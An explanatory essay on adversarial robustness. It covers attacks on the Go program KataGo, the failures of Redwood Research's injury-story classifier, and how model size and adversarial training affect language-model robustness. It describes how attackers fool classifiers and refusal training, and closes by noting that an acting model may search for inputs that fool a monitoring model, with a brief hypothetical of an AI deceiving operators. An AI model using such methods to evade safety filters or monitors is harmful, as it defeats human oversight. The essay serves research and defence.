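KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and recent versions need only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

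Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and it could win only by playing legal moves. The first weakness it found was in KataGo playing without search, which it could get to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

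Wang and colleagues then added a handwritten rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The rule covers every position in which the trick could work, so the trick never worked again. This completely removed a weakness that was short to describe and known in advance, without any training or change to the network.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a second weakness, which has been much harder to remove. The attacker lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's own stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges whether the ring can survive and plays elsewhere until the attacker can capture the whole ring, after which KataGo usually loses the game. This "cyclic attack" won all 1,048 test games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of games when it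 used 4,096 visits per move. Even at ten million visits per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of games.

The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. The same attacker beat other leading Go programs without further training. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several programs without a computer's help.

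### What three defences removed

Such a weakness should be easier to remove in Go than in image recognition. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that the programs are far stronger than people, that an attacker has a limited number of legal moves each turn, and that playing well and resisting attack need not conflict because they are the same aim. The cyclic attack is also clear enough that a person can teach a beginner to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

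The first defence came from KataGo's developer, who since December 2022 has started a small share of the program's training games from positions that contain cyclic groups, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training the attacker against the defended program, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took only 8% of the computation used for the defence. The new attacker still made KataGo form a ring, but a larger and more oblong one.

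The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the last version lost only a few percent of games to them. But each new attacker found another kind of ring, typically with a different arrangement of stones inside.

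For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network, which KataGo used at the time. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. By their estimate, the new program played at the level of the best humans when given 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and an attacker trained against it did far better.

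| Defended program | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None, KataGo in 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | New attacker without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
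| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 program won only 27% when the program used 65,536 visits. The original KataGo lost far more often than that even at ten million visits. After nine rounds of training, the separately trained attacker hardly ever won at 4,096 visits, but the attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits. The ninth-round attacker had trained for longer, using about a quarter as much computation as the program it attacked.

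Training on rings also did not fix other weaknesses. The attacker that does not use a ring relies on what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to recapture one. The recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, but the rule almost never matters in ordinary games, which may be why the network does not apply it here. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so a deeper search usually catches it.

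### Why a short description is not a short list

The theorem on attackers with k possible changes says that short lists take little data to handle, but the list for the cyclic weakness would be very long. The short description "a group of stones that forms a closed loop" covers an enormous number of positions, and k would count all of them. The loop can be large or small, the stones inside may be safe or nearly captured, and each group may have many or few empty points beside it. KataGo's developer can put only a tiny share of these positions into the training games, and ordinary training adds few more because loops are rare when the program plays itself.

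A person who understands why a loop is vulnerable can apply that understanding to all these positions. Tseng and colleagues found that the differences between their attackers' rings looked subtle to humans and barely affected how hard the rings were to defend against. The networks handled the rings they had trained on but failed on others. Similarly, the network trained on ten universal patterns was still vulnerable to an eleventh, but in Go people can easily say what the examples have in common.

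Since the transformer was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to judge a ring correctly. Their suggested remedies include training against a varied population of opponents. Some evidence from a different two-player task is discouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training, which uses such a population, by training a new opponent against the finished agent. The new opponent succeeded about 94% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% against agents trained without a league. This was one implementation on one task, so it does not rule out a better implementation for Go.

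*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) proposes a network with both convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attacker from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test consisted of 30 games from each of 24 openings taken from earlier cyclic games. This is a substantial improvement, but the attacker had never trained against the new network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost few games to that attacker, yet it lost 78% of its games to one trained to beat it.

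According to KataGo's training site, the main training run began switching in August 2026 to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. This overturns Tseng and colleagues' finding that transformers play worse for the same amount of computation. The switch was for playing strength, though, and earlier gains in strength did not remove the cyclic weakness. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview with KataGo's creator, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

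### A filter for injuries in stories

Researchers have tried similar repeated rounds of attack and training on language models. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to build a story-writing system that would never describe someone getting hurt. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described a character being injured, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was above about 0.2%.

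Such a strict limit also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This mattered little because the system could write another, and human judges rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier accepted as harmless, and a language model paraphrased these passages. The contractors wrote more using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements. After each stage, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. They measured robustness by how long it took a person to find a new failure.

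| Contractor's method | Before adversarial training | After all three stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would find about 37 failures before the training and about 18 after it. On ordinary story sentences, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. So a contractor could find a new failure in less than half an hour even though the classifier failed on fewer than one in a thousand ordinary inputs.

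Four months later, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the classifier was not robust and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning signs of the contractors' style, which would make it more likely to flag their examples without making it better at recognising injuries.

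Redwood partly attributes this to poor experimental design. The contractors mostly wrote borderline cases because the instructions rewarded low estimates rather than serious injuries, so the training data contained few of the worst failures. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat the same tactics. The model was also small, at about 300 million parameters, and had not even learned to classify the adversarial examples it was trained on.

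A larger model would understand more of the stories but might still have its own failures. In the comments on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a much larger model, recognised the injury in the exploding-eyes passage when told to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the passage had been written to fool a different model. He said the relevant test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tools.

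### Whether larger language models are more robust

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) systematically tested the effect of model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a FAR.AI study. They used models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tests were yes-or-no questions with a clear right answer, such as whether an email is spam, a film review is positive, or two passwords match. Another test measured whether Qwen2.5 models refuse harmful requests.

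The attacker could add a short string of text to each input but could not change the rest of it. Howe and colleagues used three automated attacks of different strengths and counted only the inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack. This kept a small model's ordinary mistakes from counting as a lack of robustness.

Without adversarial training, larger models were often but not always more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 were even less clear, except that larger models were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this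 to the safety training those models had already received. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation an attack needs, also found that the benefit of size differs between types of attack.

Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary inputs. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because they use more to process each example.

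This protection carried over better to some changes in the attack than to others. Models trained against the strongest attack also resisted a weaker one. When the attacker put the added text near the end of the input instead of at the very end, the larger models kept most of their robustness, but some of the smaller ones gained little from further training. When the added text came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. To a person, moving the added text is trivial, much like changing the size of the ring in Go.

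### What attack and defence cost

Howe and colleagues also compared how quickly the costs grow. They held the attack's success rate at 2% and measured how much more computation the attacker needs for each input as the defender spends more on adversarial training. The relation is roughly

$$\text{attack cost}\;\propto\;(\text{defence cost})^{s}$$

with s below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's cost. When both sides double their spending, the attack therefore succeeds more often.

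A defender does adversarial training once, while an attacker needs compute for every input. Even if the compute needed per attack grows slowly, it could still become prohibitive for an attacker who needs many successes, though it matters much less to someone who needs only one.

Howe and colleagues also compared attack and defence compute as shares of the compute used for the model's original training. When the defender used the same share, the attacker needed a larger share to attack a larger model. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues say that more efficient ways of generating attacks for training might also help the defender.

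This forecast is more hopeful than the one for image classifiers, but it assumes that the attacker keeps using the kind of attack the model trained against. The attacker could put the text somewhere else, and Howe and colleagues found that the defender's returns were even worse against a new type of attack. The Go experiments also show how hard it is to prepare a model for different attacks. Over nine rounds, finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

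### Language models in public use

Companies train their public language models to refuse harmful requests and often add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. Howe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even the most advanced models remained vulnerable despite concerted efforts to protect them. Their experiments tested adversarial training alone, so their measurements may not apply to a public model that also has filters. They suggest studying combinations of defences in the same way.

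### Designing around models that can be fooled

Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of FAR.AI argued in 2023 that designers should plan for models to remain vulnerable and build systems that stay safe when one of their models is fooled. They were particularly concerned about training methods in which one model learns to produce whatever a second model rates highly. Such training is in effect a search for adversarial examples against the second model, even if nobody intends an attack.

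The record in Go supports their premise. Several defences failed against a weakness that beginners can learn to avoid, so it would be unwise to rely on any single network being robust. It is harder to say how much a system gains from using several networks. Suppose that two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but if the same inputs fool both, the second filter adds nothing. The cyclic attack worked on Go programs from different developers and, occasionally, on a transformer it had not been trained against. Combining weak detectors of adversarial images also added little protection. A backup network with a similar design and similar training may therefore fail against the same attacks as the original.

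Safeguards of a different kind look more promising. The rule about passing eliminated one weakness, and extra search protects fairly well against the gift attack. Redwood's strict limit worked on ordinary stories because the system was free to discard many harmless sentences. A company can also limit how often someone may try, which would help a good deal if finding each failure takes half an hour of repeated attempts. It would help less against an attack like the cyclic attack, which people can develop on one program and use unchanged on another. The case for tolerant systems is therefore sound, but they need parts that fail for different reasons.

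### Vision as a small version of the alignment problem

Stanislav Fort, who designed the multi-resolution defence with Balaji Lakshminarayanan, argued in 2024 that adversarial examples in vision are a small version of the problem of aligning AI with what people want. People can recognise a cat but cannot write down the rule they use, so a network has to learn it from examples. In his account, an adversarial example is a case where the network learned a different rule. If researchers cannot make a network agree with people about small changes to photographs, where anyone can check the answer, Fort sees little reason to expect them to succeed with human values, which are much harder to specify and check.

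Redwood's classifier supports part of this argument. It had to learn a concept that people recognise easily but struggle to define. Much as an image classifier does, it performed well on ordinary inputs but made serious errors on inputs found by searching for failures.

The aim of Go is exactly specified, and KataGo was trained directly on winning and losing, yet it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. They can therefore arise even when training rewards exactly what people want. Solving them in vision might show how to make a network apply a concept consistently, which would be valuable, but it would not show how to choose the right concept.

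Ziegler's account of the Redwood project also suggests that alignment could be easier than vision in one respect, because the system only has to refrain from certain complicated actions and does not have to classify every possible input correctly. Redwood's classifier could fail because it did not understand a sentence, and an image classifier can fail for similar reasons. But the disasters that most worry Redwood, such as a system breaking into a data centre and deceiving its operators, would require skill. A system with that skill would presumably understand what it was doing and could refrain.

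Ziegler presents this as a hope that still needs testing. The hope applies only to the system that acts. If a second model has to recognise dangerous actions by the first, the second model is again a classifier, and the first may be searching for inputs that fool it. Fort's comparison fits the second model much better than the first.
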